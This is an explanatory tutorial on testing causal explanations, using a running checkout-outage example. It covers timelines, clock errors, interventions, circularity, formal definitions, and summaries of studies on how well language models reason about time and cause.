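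An explanation contradicts itself if a derived relation conflicts with a stated one, as when A is before B, B is before C and C is before A. In a long explanation, the easiest way to find such a conflict is to list every start and end as a separate point, treat points that coincide as one, and draw an arrow from each earlier point to each later one. If following the arrows leads back to a point already visited, no set of real times could fit the explanation. This test finds every contradiction as long as each stated relation is definite. If some relations are left open, such as by allowing that A came before B or overlapped it, contradictions are generally much harder to find, and deriving relations three events at a time can miss one.

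Careful people also contradict themselves when they label the order of events. Sakhawat and colleagues labelled the relations between events in 360 stories and later found 640 contradictions in their labels, all in 32 of the stories. In each contradiction, they had labelled event A as meeting B (ending exactly when B began), B as meeting C, and A as meeting C. This is impossible because B takes up time, so A must have ended before C began.

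Suppose the model in the checkout case had added that the leak began when customers kept retrying their failed payments. Each link sounds reasonable, but together they require the leak to start before the database slowdown, the slowdown before the errors, the errors before the retries, and the retries no later than the leak, which is impossible. Splitting the leak in two might repair the explanation, with a slow leak before 14:05 and a faster one after the retries. Faults often make themselves worse in this way. But this is a new explanation, and it needs evidence of the earlier leak.

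A timeline can also test a model's account of its own answer, because each piece of a language model's output can depend only on what came before it. Suppose the model writes that it identified the payment host as the cause because a chart showed memory use rising steeply. If the log shows that it opened the chart after writing its diagnosis, the chart did not produce the diagnosis. A justification written after an answer can still be faithful, though, if it describes something that influenced the model before it answered.

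### When it happened and when the system recorded it

The records of the checkout failure put the memory alert at 14:11, six minutes after the database slowed. It would be a mistake to reject the model's explanation for that reason, because a record shows when a system wrote something down:

time of event = time of record − recording delay − clock error

Here the clock error is the amount by which the clock runs fast, and it is negative if the clock runs slow.

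Suppose the alert fires only after memory use has been over its limit for five minutes. By the payment host's clock, memory use then crossed the limit at 14:06, which still looks too late because the database slowed at 14:05. But if that clock may be wrong by up to two minutes in either direction, and the shop's other clocks are accurate, the crossing happened between 14:04 and 14:08. That range includes both the database slowdown and the first checkout errors at 14:07, so the crossing may have come before or after either one. It certainly came after the engineer's setting change at 14:02.

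In general, the order of two events is certain only when their ranges of possible times do not overlap. When the order is uncertain, the test result should stay undecided. Counting it as a pass would overstate the support for the explanation, and counting it as a failure could mean rejecting a true explanation.

The crossing is also a different event from the start of the leak. A slow leak might have begun hours earlier, so a crossing at 14:08 would not show that the leak started too late. The relevant event is the one that the supposed mechanism depends on. If the payment software runs normally until memory reaches the limit, the crossing had to happen by 14:05 for the explanation to hold. If the software starts to malfunction sooner, the investigator needs the memory readings themselves.

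An event that both machines recorded can narrow the range. Suppose the payment host's log shows it sending a request at 14:03:30, and the database's log shows that request arriving at 14:02:00. A request cannot arrive before it is sent, so the host's clock must be at least 90 seconds fast. It is at most 120 seconds fast. Subtracting those amounts from 14:06 puts the crossing between 14:04:00 and 14:04:30. That is before the database slowed, so the explanation passes this test.

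Delays like this are common outside computing. A disease can begin years before it is diagnosed, which is one reason Hill's question about whether diet or illness came first is hard to answer from medical records. Clock errors can also be much larger than two minutes. A log in the wrong time zone is usually off by whole hours, enough to reverse the order of almost all the events in the checkout case.

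### The post hoc fallacy

Showing that one event came before another does not prove that it was the cause. Inferring cause from order alone is the post hoc fallacy, from the Latin *post hoc, ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". Hume insisted that causes come before their effects, but he also recognized that one thing can come just before another, and right next to it, without being its cause.

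The setting change at 14:02 is an obvious suspect in the checkout case because it came three minutes before the slowdown. The strength of this evidence depends on how often engineers change settings. If they make 40 changes at random times in an eight-hour day, a three-minute period contains an average of 40 × 3/480 = 0.25 changes. The chance that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−0.25), so about 22% of slowdowns would follow a change this closely even if every change were harmless. If the engineers make only one change in a 40-hour week, the chance falls to about 1 in 800, and the timing is much better evidence. It is still not proof, because the engineer may have changed the setting in response to the first signs of trouble.

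*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) found that language models could make the same error. The researchers tested whether models could work out causes they had not read about. They invented 100 events with names such as "event10", linked them in a hidden causal graph, and fine-tuned Llama 2 models, meaning they trained them further, on sentences about which event came before which. They then compared the probabilities the models assigned to three statements: X causes Y, Y causes X, and neither causes the other.

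The model's first mistake was to infer causes from the order of words, which is cruder than the post hoc fallacy of inferring them from the order of events. When the training sentences always mentioned X before Y, the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, picked "X causes Y" 93% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the test worded it as "Y is caused by X". Training on sentences such as "Y followed X" had the opposite effect, although they describe the same order of events. Larger models did no better, but rewording even a tenth of the training sentences reduced the problem.

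After the researchers mixed the wording, the models learned something about time. In 77% of cases, the smallest model correctly concluded that a later event did not cause an earlier one, compared with 50% for guessing. But models of every size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, also concluded that the earlier event caused the later one more often than the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. The largest models did this most often.

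Joshi and colleagues then added sentences stating that some pairs of events were causally related and others were not. For pairs without such a sentence, the model now chose "neither causes the other" more often than "X causes Y". The researchers took this as a sign that fine-tuning can correct the fallacy, and it does show that the model had stopped treating order as proof. However, X did cause Y in the hidden graph for every test pair, so the model's new answer was false. When only the order is known, the sensible answer is that the cause is unknown, but that was not an option in the test. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are best read as describing models of that time.

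### How well newer models put events in order

Sakhawat and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026. They wrote 360 stories that rarely used dates, so a reader had to work out the order from phrases such as "twelve days later" or "had already left". Each model received a story and a numbered list of its events, typically 17, and had to give one of Allen's relations for every pair of events, for a total of 101,880 pairs across all the stories.

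The five models were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, Qwen3.7-Flash and Mistral-Nemo. They were inexpensive to use (the whole experiment cost about $9), so the results do not show what the strongest models can do. Mistral-Nemo produced hardly any usable answers.

The models' low overall scores partly reflect formatting errors. DeepSeek did best, getting 45% of pairs right, while answering "before" every time would have scored 61%. The models had to write their answers as a large grid, and the researchers discarded any row with the wrong number of symbols and counted its missing answers as wrong. Of the answers DeepSeek gave in usable rows, 75% were right. When the researchers recovered what they could from the faulty rows, its overall score rose to about the same level as always answering "before".

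Stories often mention a later event first, as in a flashback. For pairs in which one event ended before the other began, the models did worse when the story mentioned the later event first. Missing answers again count as wrong.

| Model | Told in order | Told out of order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen | 25.7% | 17.5% |

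Pairs of events told out of order might be harder for another reason, such as being further apart in the text. The researchers therefore fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They held constant the correct relation and the distance between the sentences, and found no significant effect of telling events out of order.

That regression could not have settled the question. The models had two clues to the order of events, the story and the numbered list, and either could mislead them. The researchers scored each pair in list order, so "after" was correct exactly when the list put the later event first. Holding the correct relation constant therefore also held the list order constant, and the regression could not show what happened when both clues were misleading.

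The researchers then left out the correct relation and added a term for the combination of the two clues. This term was significant in three of the four models. For DeepSeek the odds ratio was 0.22, so when both clues misled the model, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth of what the two separate effects would predict. For GPT-6-Luna the ratio was 0.47, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

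The answers the models gave show the same pattern. DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% of before-and-after pairs when at most one clue was misleading, and on 74% when both were. Gemini relied mainly on the list, and its accuracy was 38% or lower whenever the list put the later event first, regardless of the order in the story. It is therefore safer not to copy a flashback's order into the list when asking a model to check the order of events. Rewording an ordering question can also change a model's answer, a weakness that counterfactual-consistency prompting is meant to correct.

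Shorter lists of events also help. DeepSeek's accuracy on the pairs it answered was 82% in stories with 8 to 15 events and 69% in stories with more than 40.

Finding no contradiction in a model's timeline is weak evidence that the timeline is right. DeepSeek contradicted itself in only 0.3% of pairs, for example by answering both that A came before B and that B came before A, yet a quarter of its answers were wrong. Qwen contradicted itself in 38% of pairs. The researchers also used a program to find the consistent timeline closest to each model's answers, but this improved accuracy on the answers already given by at most 2.5 percentage points. Most of the models' errors came from misreading the story. DeepSeek could have derived the right relation from two of its own correct answers in only 4% of its errors on events at least two sentences apart. Checking each stated time against the text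 or log it came from is therefore worth doing before looking for contradictions.

The human labels are also uncertain. The researchers did not measure how often different people would agree on them, and they consider "meets" the least reliable label. Counting "meets" as "before" did not change the ranking of the models.

### Finished and unfinished actions

The form of a verb can affect which event a reader takes to be the cause. "Rob was washing the dishes" leaves open whether he finished, while "Rob washed the dishes" means that he did. Linguists call this difference grammatical aspect. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) used 16 short stories, each in two versions that differed in the form of one verb. In one story, Rob is busy with the dishes, Alisha waters the plants and arranges flowers, and several sentences later there is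 a loud noise. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1, what caused the noise.

Like people in earlier studies, the models were more likely to identify the dishes as the cause when Rob "was washing" them than when he "washed" them. With "was washing", most models chose the dishes less often than people did, although the larger models came closer to the human rate. With "washed", about a third of people still chose the dishes, and the models were much less likely to.

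The models also had trouble with verb meanings. In stories where Lena "was running" down the stairs, people accepted 71% of the time that she was not yet downstairs, while the models accepted this 18% of the time. Where she "ran" down the stairs, people and models both correctly judged 88% of the time that she was downstairs. These models are older than the ones Sakhawat and colleagues tested, and newer ones may do better.

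A verb's form is a poor guide to causes, because a finished action can leave behind something that causes a later event. Rob may have finished the dishes and left a stack of plates that later fell over. In the checkout case, "an engineer changed a database setting" describes an action that ended at 14:02, three minutes before the database slowed, but the new setting stayed in force. Showing the setting on the timeline as its own interval, from 14:02 onwards, makes clear that it could still affect the database at 14:05.

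## Testing which event is the cause and which the effect

A flagpole 10 metres high stands on level ground while the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Its shadow is also 10 metres long, because

shadow length = pole height / tan(angle of the sun)

and tan 45° is 1. Anyone who knows the angle can use this formula to calculate the shadow from the pole or the pole from the shadow. But only the pole explains the shadow. The example is a well-known objection to Hempel's account of explanation, which would accept both calculations, since each derives its conclusion from true premises and a law.

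Checking which event came first is not much help in telling cause from effect. If the top of a flagpole is 14 metres from the tip of its shadow, light takes about 47 nanoseconds to travel between them, and nobody needs to measure that delay to know that the shadow depends on the pole. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, also points out that many records, such as quarterly economic figures, are too coarse to show the order of events.

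Time order can even suggest the wrong cause. A barometer's reading falls before a storm but does not cause it. Low air pressure causes both. Suppose the pressure drops on one day in five, the barometer always registers the drop, and a storm follows three times in four but never comes on other days. Then a low reading means a 75% chance of a storm. If somebody pushes the needle down on a day chosen at random, the chance is only 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%, the same as if they had left it alone.

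### What would change if somebody intervened

Woodward uses interventions to define causes. In the simple version of his account, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must not affect Y except through X, and it must not be correlated with another cause of Y. Nobody has to carry out the intervention, because the definition concerns what would happen if they did.

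This shows that the flagpole's height affects the length of its shadow, and not the reverse. Sawing the pole in half would shorten the shadow to 5 metres. Replacing the sun with a lamp at 60 degrees would shorten the full pole's shadow to 5.8 metres. Screening the pole from sunlight would remove the shadow, but the pole would still be 10 metres high.

People can often work out the causal direction without intervening themselves, because something else changes one of the factors. As the sun rises from 30 to 60 degrees, the shadow of a 10-metre pole shrinks from 17.3 metres to 5.8 metres, while the pole's height stays the same. If the shadow and the sun's angle jointly determined the pole's height, the shadow's length would have to change with the sun's angle by exactly the right amount to keep the pole at 10 metres, which would be an extraordinary coincidence between two supposedly independent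 causes. Woodward argues more generally that factors with no causal connection are usually statistically independent, so an account that requires them to vary together is probably wrong. He also discusses another clue, whether a relationship still holds when conditions change, which belongs with tests in other contexts.

### Whether the direction depends on the question

Hempel thought people's preference for explaining effects by their causes was a fact about psychology. Van Fraassen (1980) held that the context of a question decides what counts as a relevant answer. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, he tells a story in which a shadow seems to explain a tower.

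A guest at a French country house asks why a tower must cast such a long shadow over the terrace. His host, the Chevalier, replies that the tower's height determines the shadow, and that he built it 175 feet high in 1930 because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 that year. A housemaid later tells the guest that the Chevalier had killed a maid he loved, and that the tower marks the spot. In her version, the tower is that high because he wanted its shadow to cover, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first declared his love.

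The story is clever, but the housemaid's explanation depends on the shadow the Chevalier *wanted*, and he wanted it before he built the tower:

wanted shadow → height of tower → actual shadow

If he had chosen a terrace further away, he would have built a taller tower. If a neighbour had later put up a screen that blocked the evening sun, the tower would still have been 175 feet high. The guest's question determines which of the two causal relations he needs to hear about, but it doesn't change the direction of either.

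Woodward replies more generally that some procedures reliably identify causal direction from facts about the world, without using information about anybody's interests. Elliott and Lange (2022), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, object that this does not refute the psychological view, which holds that people supply the direction. Someone with that view can accept that objective facts show which way people will judge the direction to run. To refute the view, Woodward would have to show that the direction itself consists of facts independent of psychology.

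Elliott and Lange also imagine someone blowing up flagpoles over the course of a day so that the heights of the observed poles happen to correlate with the sun's angle. Height and angle would no longer be statistically independent, but the poles would still cause the shadows. This is a good objection to defining causal direction as independence, and it shows that a pattern in the records can mislead. But it gives no reason to doubt the result of sawing a pole in half, since both sides would expect the shadow to get shorter. An investigator can therefore test an explanation without settling the philosophical dispute.

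### Equations do not have a direction

Like the shadow formula, an equation can be rearranged, and it shows which values can occur together but not which quantity affects which. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. In a sealed rigid tank, the volume is fixed, so heating the gas raises its pressure. In a cylinder with a freely moving piston, the weight on the piston fixes the pressure, so heating the gas increases its volume. The same equation describes both cases, but their causal graphs differ. To draw the arrows, an investigator has to specify which quantities are set from outside the system and which one responds.

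Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, had to make this choice for 100 simulated scenarios built around scientific formulas. Each scenario has 16 to 25 variables and a known causal graph, and the researchers checked that each formula pointed the right way. One scenario converts the air pressure at a weather station to its equivalent at sea level:

sea-level pressure = station pressure × exp(gz/RT)

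Here g is the strength of gravity, z the station's height, R a constant for dry air and T a temperature adjusted for humidity. For example, a pressure of 900 hectopascals at 1,000 metres and 15°C corresponds to about 1,013 at sea level. The formula would also give the 900 from the 1,013, but in the scenario the sea-level figure is calculated from the station's reading. Correcting a faulty barometer would change the sea-level figure, but typing a different sea-level figure into the weather report would not change the air pressure at the station.

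Recovering the arrows from numbers alone is difficult. Li and colleagues tested 18 specialised programs for finding causal graphs, none of them language models, on 1,000 rows of data from each scenario. The best achieved an F₁ score of 0.52 for the arrows it found, compared with 0.20 for a control that put the variables in random order. The researchers then replaced 200 of the rows with results of interventions, keeping the total at 1,000. Of the seven programs that could use these results, five improved modestly, one stayed the same and one got worse. The highest score among the seven rose from 0.47 to 0.53.

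### Testing an explanation against its rivals

To test "X caused Y", an investigator should write down two rival explanations, that Y caused X and that something else caused both, and then find an intervention whose result would differ depending on which explanation is true.

In the checkout case, the model's explanation was that a memory leak on the payment host had slowed the database. But the slow database could instead have caused the host's memory use to rise, because requests take up memory while they wait. Or the engineer's setting change at 14:02 might have caused both problems separately, for instance by making the database send much larger replies. These would have filled the host's memory and kept the database busy.

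| Account | Restart the payment host | Restore the old setting | Keep the old setting but delay the database's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory slowed the database | Database speeds up | Neither problem improves | Memory stays normal |
| The new setting slowed the database, and waiting requests filled the memory | Database stays slow | Both problems improve | Memory fills |
| The new setting slowed the database and filled the memory separately | Database stays slow | Both problems improve | Memory stays normal |

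Suppose the shop restarts the payment host. This clears its memory, but the database's delay stays at 200 milliseconds and the memory soon fills again. When the shop then restores the old setting, the delay falls to 20 milliseconds and memory use drops without another restart. Both results count against the model's explanation. The drop in memory use also suggests that there was no leak, because a leaking program does not release its memory.

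The two accounts in which the setting is the cause predict the same results so far, so the shop still needs to run the experiment in the last column, which it can do on a test copy of the system. According to the corrected clock times, the memory crossed its limit shortly before the database slowed. This is weak evidence that the setting caused the two problems separately.

Real interventions rarely change only one thing. Restarting the payment host clears its memory but also stops it sending requests for a while. If the delay had fallen after the restart, the lighter load might have been the cause. Similarly, if an engineer restored the setting just as customers gave up and left, the drop in traffic could also explain the recovery. Switching the setting back and forth several times on the test copy, with steady traffic, would rule out traffic as the cause.

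### When the trigger has already done its damage

A defender of the memory explanation could reply that full memory might have made the payment host send the same requests again and again, leaving the database with a backlog that lasted after the restart. The restart shows that full memory was not *keeping* the database slow, but full memory could still have slowed it in the first place.

This objection is fair, and it also applies to successful cures. Water puts out a fire even though a lack of water did not start it. If restoring the setting also made the database restart and drop its backlog, the recovery would be weak evidence that the setting had caused the problem.

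The shop can test this by intervening before the damage occurs. On a test copy, it can replay the afternoon's traffic under the old and new settings, each with normal and with deliberately restricted memory. If the database slows whenever the new setting is used, and never from restricted memory alone, the setting is the cause. If restricted memory slows it under the old setting, the defender's objection has some merit.

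When nobody can replay the event, similar past cases are the next best evidence. If a nightly backup slows the database, engineers can check whether the payment host's memory then fills up. They can also check whether the database slowed down after the payment host ran out of memory for a reason unrelated to the database.

### Explanations that go round in a circle

Two causal claims can each be reasonable but explain nothing together. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2025) gives the example of two neighbouring houses, where a fire in either one would spread to the other. If both are on fire, someone could say that the first is burning because of the second and the second because of the first. This account gives each fire a cause but doesn't explain how the burning started.

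Circular support is easy to detect with a list of the events and their stated causes:

1. Mark every event that has a cause outside the circle, such as a lightning strike on the first house.
2. Mark any event whose stated causes are enough to produce it and already have marks.
3. Repeat until nothing new gets a mark.

If the target event remains unmarked, the explanation is circular. Lightning would give the first house a mark and then the second, but without lightning or another source of fire, neither house gets one. Rückschloß and Weitkämper use a formal version of this idea to rule out causes that support only each other.

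The checkout explanation would fail this test if someone tried to fix it by saying that full memory slowed the database and the slow database filled the memory. As with the customers' retries, splitting the problems into earlier and later stages would remove the loop but leave the first stage unexplained.

The evidence for an explanation can also be circular. If the only reason to believe in the leak is that the database slowed down, the slowdown cannot independently confirm that the leak caused it. The explanation might still be true, just as someone who infers a fire from smoke can be right that the fire caused the smoke. But it needs other evidence before anyone should prefer it to rival explanations.

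### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned these ideas into a formal definition of an explanation, which Halpern and Pass (2025) set out and extend in *Causality Without Causal Models*. It depends on a definition of a cause, which they illustrate with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's throw is just as accurate, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown. The but-for test therefore fails to identify her throw as a cause.

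Halpern and Pearl solve this by holding some actual facts fixed while changing the proposed cause. One such fact is that Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If that is held fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause under this method, because showing that it was would require holding fixed that Suzy's rock missed, and her rock actually hit.

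An explanation, on their definition, is relative to what a person considers possible. It has to meet four conditions:

- Whenever the stated facts and the target event both hold, at least one of those facts is a cause of the event or part of one.
- In every situation the person considers possible, making the stated facts true would produce the event.
- No smaller set of the stated facts would meet these two conditions.
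- The person considers it possible that the stated facts and the event both hold.

The explanation is trivial if the person, knowing that the event happened, already knows the stated facts too.

Suppose a passer-by knows that Suzy threw a rock and that the bottle broke, but not whether Billy threw one too or, if he did, whose rock hit first. "Suzy threw" is not an explanation for the passer-by because Billy's rock may have broken the bottle, and "Billy threw" fails because Suzy's rock may have broken it. "Suzy and Billy both threw" meets all the conditions, because their throws would certainly break the bottle and, in each case where both threw, one of the throws was the cause.

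None of the conditions requires the explanation to be true. If Billy never threw, "Suzy and Billy both threw" would still count as an explanation for this passer-by, because the definition describes what would count as one for someone with limited knowledge. A true explanation must also match what happened, and checking that here means finding out whose rock broke the bottle.

Halpern and Pass discuss a case in which the definition of a cause gives an odd result. Bob runs away from a bomb that he could have defused with a 100-digit code. Even if he didn't know the code, the definition counts his running away as a cause of the explosion, because entering the right code would have prevented it. They describe a variant based on which code he would have entered had he stayed. Under this variant, running away is a cause if he knew the code but not if he didn't, which seems more reasonable.

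Counterfactuals can get the direction of causes wrong when they reason from an effect back to its cause, which philosophers call backtracking. "If the shadow had been 5 metres long, the pole would have been 5 metres high" sounds right when read this way. If backtracking is allowed, Billy's throw can wrongly count as a cause of the broken bottle. This happens if, in the most similar situation where Billy doesn't throw, the other child doesn't throw either, so the bottle survives. To test direction, it is therefore better to ask what would happen if somebody stopped Billy from throwing than what must have been different if he hadn't thrown.

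### Whether models can tell an explanation from a related fact

A language model may accept a true statement as an explanation because it is about the right subject. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) tested this with 3,008 questions from school textbooks, exams and online materials. Each question gave an assertion and a proposed reason, and the models had to answer yes or no to whether the reason explained the assertion. For example, the cerebellum coordinates movement and the medulla controls coughing, but the second fact does not explain the first.

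Both statements were true in 1,895 of the questions, and in 1,177 of these the reason was a real explanation, so always answering yes would have been right 62% of the time. The best of the 21 models were right 79% of the time. The table shows results for six of the models on these questions. Its last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error and is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

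| Model | Real explanations accepted | Other true statements rejected | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 80% | 76% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 90% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |

Even the 72-billion-parameter model accepted about a third of the true statements that explained nothing. The models did better when one of the statements was false, and most of the larger ones then rejected the explanation at least 85% of the time. This suggests they were better at spotting a false statement than a missing connection.

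Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sceptical. This holds for the Llama and Qwen 2.5 models, but the smallest and largest Gemma models both rejected 36% of the true statements that explained nothing.

They also conclude that models rely heavily on how similar the two statements are in meaning. The evidence for this is weaker. Among the non-explanations, the pairs that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrongly accepted had an average similarity of 0.580, and the pairs it rejected had 0.547. That gap is less than half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap a great deal. The evidence is also only correlational. A stronger test would be to reword the statements to make them more or less similar without changing what they mean, and see whether the answers change.

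About a quarter of the benchmark's questions are mathematical, such as why one angle must be 110 degrees if its neighbour is 70, and there the reason is a theorem rather than a cause. All the models tested were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores should not be taken as estimates for the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Checking causal derivations with a program

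Once an explanation has a causal graph, a program can check what follows from it. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a program called DoVerifier for this purpose. It takes a graph and a formula written by a language model, and searches for a series of permitted steps that turns the formula into the reference answer. The steps come from probability theory and from Pearl's do-calculus, which has three rules:

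- Add or remove an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, given everything else in the formula.
- Replace an intervention with an observation, or the reverse, when the graph implies that both would give the same probability.
- Add or remove an intervention that has no effect on the outcome.

Each rule applies only if the graph meets an exact condition. In the barometer case, low pressure has an arrow to the reading and an arrow to the storm. Moving the needle therefore has no effect on the storm, and the third rule gives

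P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm) = 0.15

He and colleagues tried the program on answers to CLadder, a set of causal questions in ordinary language. They compared it with exact matching, which accepts only the reference formula as written, and with a judge model. The table shows the share of answers each method counted as correct.

| Model that answered | Exact matching | Judge model | DoVerifier |
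|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

For Mistral, exact matching missed more than a third of the answers that the program could show to be correct. For the Instruct version of Llama, the two methods differed by only two percentage points. The judge model marked fewer answers correct than exact matching did for two of the four models, so it must have rejected some answers that were identical to the reference. All four models were small, and the results are better evidence about the grading methods than about how well current models reason.

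The program takes the direction of the arrows for granted. If a model draws an arrow from the barometer to the storm and leaves out the air pressure, the rules give

P(storm | do(low reading)) = P(storm | low reading) = 0.75

A conclusion can follow correctly from a causal graph that is itself wrong, such as one in which a barometer's reading causes the weather. Testing that graph requires moving the needle by hand to see whether the weather changes, or finding records of what the weather did when a barometer broke.

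## Testing whether the chain of causes accounts for the outcome

Even if the shop's tests confirm that the new setting slowed the database and that a slow database can make checkout fail, the slowdown may have been too small to cause the errors. The database's delay rose to 200 milliseconds per request. If checkout gives up on an order after five seconds and sends only one database request per order, that delay would cause no errors. But if it sends 30 requests one after another, the delays add up to six seconds and every order fails.

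The stated causes have to make the event being explained likely, or at least much more likely than usual. An explanation can fail this test even if every link in it is strong. For example, someone might claim that a fire alarm went off because a meteorite hit the roof and started a fire. In this illustration, a meteorite hits the house on one day in 100 million, one strike in 100 starts a fire, and a fire always sets off the alarm. Nothing else starts fires, but burnt toast sets off the alarm on 1% of days. A strike then makes a fire 100 million times as likely, and a fire makes the alarm certain, but a strike raises the chance of the alarm only from 1% to about 2%.

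### Scoring an explanation

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, define two scores that measure this. The target explanation score compares the usual chance of the target event with its chance if somebody made the stated causes happen:

target score = 1 − log P(target | do(causes)) / log P(target)

The score is 1 if the causes make the target event certain, 0 if they don't change its probability, and negative if they make it less likely. For the meteorite and the alarm, the score is 1 − log 0.0199 / log 0.01, or about 0.15.

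Because it uses logarithms, the score measures increases in probability by orders of magnitude. Suppose an outcome needs both a one-in-a-billion event and a one-in-ten event. Bringing about the rarer event raises the outcome's chance from one in ten billion to one in ten, which gives a score of 0.9, although the probability has increased by only 0.1. Haghighat and Janzing prefer logarithms because they think a much rarer factor deserves much more attention. That is useful for explaining a past disaster, but someone deciding whether to evacuate a building would want to know that the chance is still only 10%.

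The pathway explanation score is stricter, because the intermediate events must become likely too:

pathway score = 1 − log P(target and all intermediate events | do(root causes)) / log P(target)

A meteorite strike leads to both a fire and an alarm 1% of the time. The alarm's usual chance is also 1%, so the pathway score is about 0. The target score was higher only because it also included alarms from burnt toast. The pathway score can never exceed the target score, and adding an unlikely detail to a story lowers its pathway score. A negative pathway score means that the story, even given its root causes, is less likely than the event it is meant to explain.

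### A chain of four events

Haghighat and Janzing illustrate the pathway score with four abstract events, each of which can happen only if the one before it has happened. A power failure on a hospital ward would fit their numbers:

| Event | Chance, given the event before | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| The mains supply fails | 1/1,000 | 3/8 |
| The backup generator receives the signal to start | 1 | 0 |
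| The generator does not start | 1/1,000 | 3/8 |
| The battery fails too, and the ward goes dark | 1/100 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the chances gives a probability of 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) that the ward goes dark. If the explanation names only the mains failure as a root cause, the other three events still have a combined chance of 1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁵, so the score is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. If it also names the generator's failure, only the battery's 1/100 remains, and the score rises to 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

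A root cause in this sense is an event that earlier events in the chain did not make likely, so it need not come first. The generator's failure to start is a root cause, but the signal to the generator is not, because it always follows a mains failure. "The mains failed" is a poor explanation of the dark ward because hospitals have generators for mains failures.

Counting the last event as a root cause too would bring the score to 1, but the dark ward would then be part of its own explanation. Haghighat and Janzing therefore balance a high score against a short list of root causes. They suggest repeatedly adding the event that raises the score most until the score is reasonably close to 1.

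A quick version of the test needs only the frequency of each event. If an event is much rarer than its supposed causes, those causes usually occur without it, which limits how high the score can be. In the hospital, the generator gets the signal on one day in 1,000 but fails to start on only one day in a million, a gap of three orders of magnitude. The ward goes dark on one day in 100 million, a gap of another two. With the mains failure as the only root cause, the score cannot exceed 1 − (3 + 2)/8, or 3/8.

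### Necessary causes and sufficient causes

A low score does not show that an explanation is false. Even if only one chimney spark in 10,000 sets fire to a roof, a spark may have started a particular fire. Haghighat and Janzing discuss an outcome that needs both a rare event and a second, much rarer one. The first event passes the but-for test because the outcome would not have happened without it, yet they give it little weight because it almost never has an effect. They chose to measure interventions rather than counterfactuals because they wanted claims that apply to many cases and are easy to test. When judging a single event, it is better to read a low score as a sign that the explanation leaves out something important or that chance played a large part.

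People often use the word "cause" without distinguishing whether the cause was necessary for the target event or sufficient to produce it. Two other probabilities measure these separately. The probability of necessity is the chance that, when the cause and the target event both happened, the target event would not have happened without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, when neither happened, adding the cause would have produced the target event.

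These can be very different. In an example from Haghighat and Janzing, an event has a chance of one in a trillion, and a certain cause raises it to one in 100. The explanation score is 5/6, but the probability of sufficiency is only about 1%. The probability of necessity is almost 1, because they prove that

probability of necessity ≥ 1 − P(target)^score

This holds if the cause never prevents the event and nothing else influences both. A very rare event has few opportunities to happen, so if it happens just after something that made it ten billion times as likely, a second, unrelated cause is improbable.

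The argument is much weaker for common events. If a meteorite hits the roof and the alarm goes off that day, the probability that the strike was necessary is about 50%, since toast could have set off the alarm anyway, so it is still worth checking the toaster after finding a hole in the roof.

### Missing background conditions

An explanation can also score badly because it leaves out an ordinary fact. In an example adapted from Haghighat and Janzing, a workshop flips a coin each morning to decide whether to use a flammable solvent. On tails, it uses no solvent and the heater is on all day. On heads, it uses the solvent and keeps the heater off, except on one such day in 1,000, when someone forgets to turn it off. A fire breaks out whenever the heater is on while the solvent is in use, which happens on one day in 2,000.

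"The workshop burned because the heater was on" names a real cause. But the heater is on every other day, and on those days a fire breaks out about one time in 1,000. A score based on these records is only 0.09. Adding that the workshop was using solvent brings the pathway score to 0.91:

1 − log(1/2) / log(1/2,000) ≈ 0.91

If somebody turns the heater on without looking at the coin, the chance of a fire is 1/2. The heater looks about 500 times safer in the records because people nearly always turn it off on solvent days. Using solvent and running the heater are both common and only the combination is unusual, so a search for unusual events would miss the solvent.

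To find a missing condition, an investigator can look for occasions when the stated causes were present but the target event did not happen, and check what was different. Suppose the shop finds that its database was just as slow one day last month, but checkout worked. If a software update has since raised the number of requests per order from 3 to 30, the slow database explains the errors only together with the update. Three requests would have taken 0.6 seconds, within the five-second limit.

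### Asking a model about its own explanation

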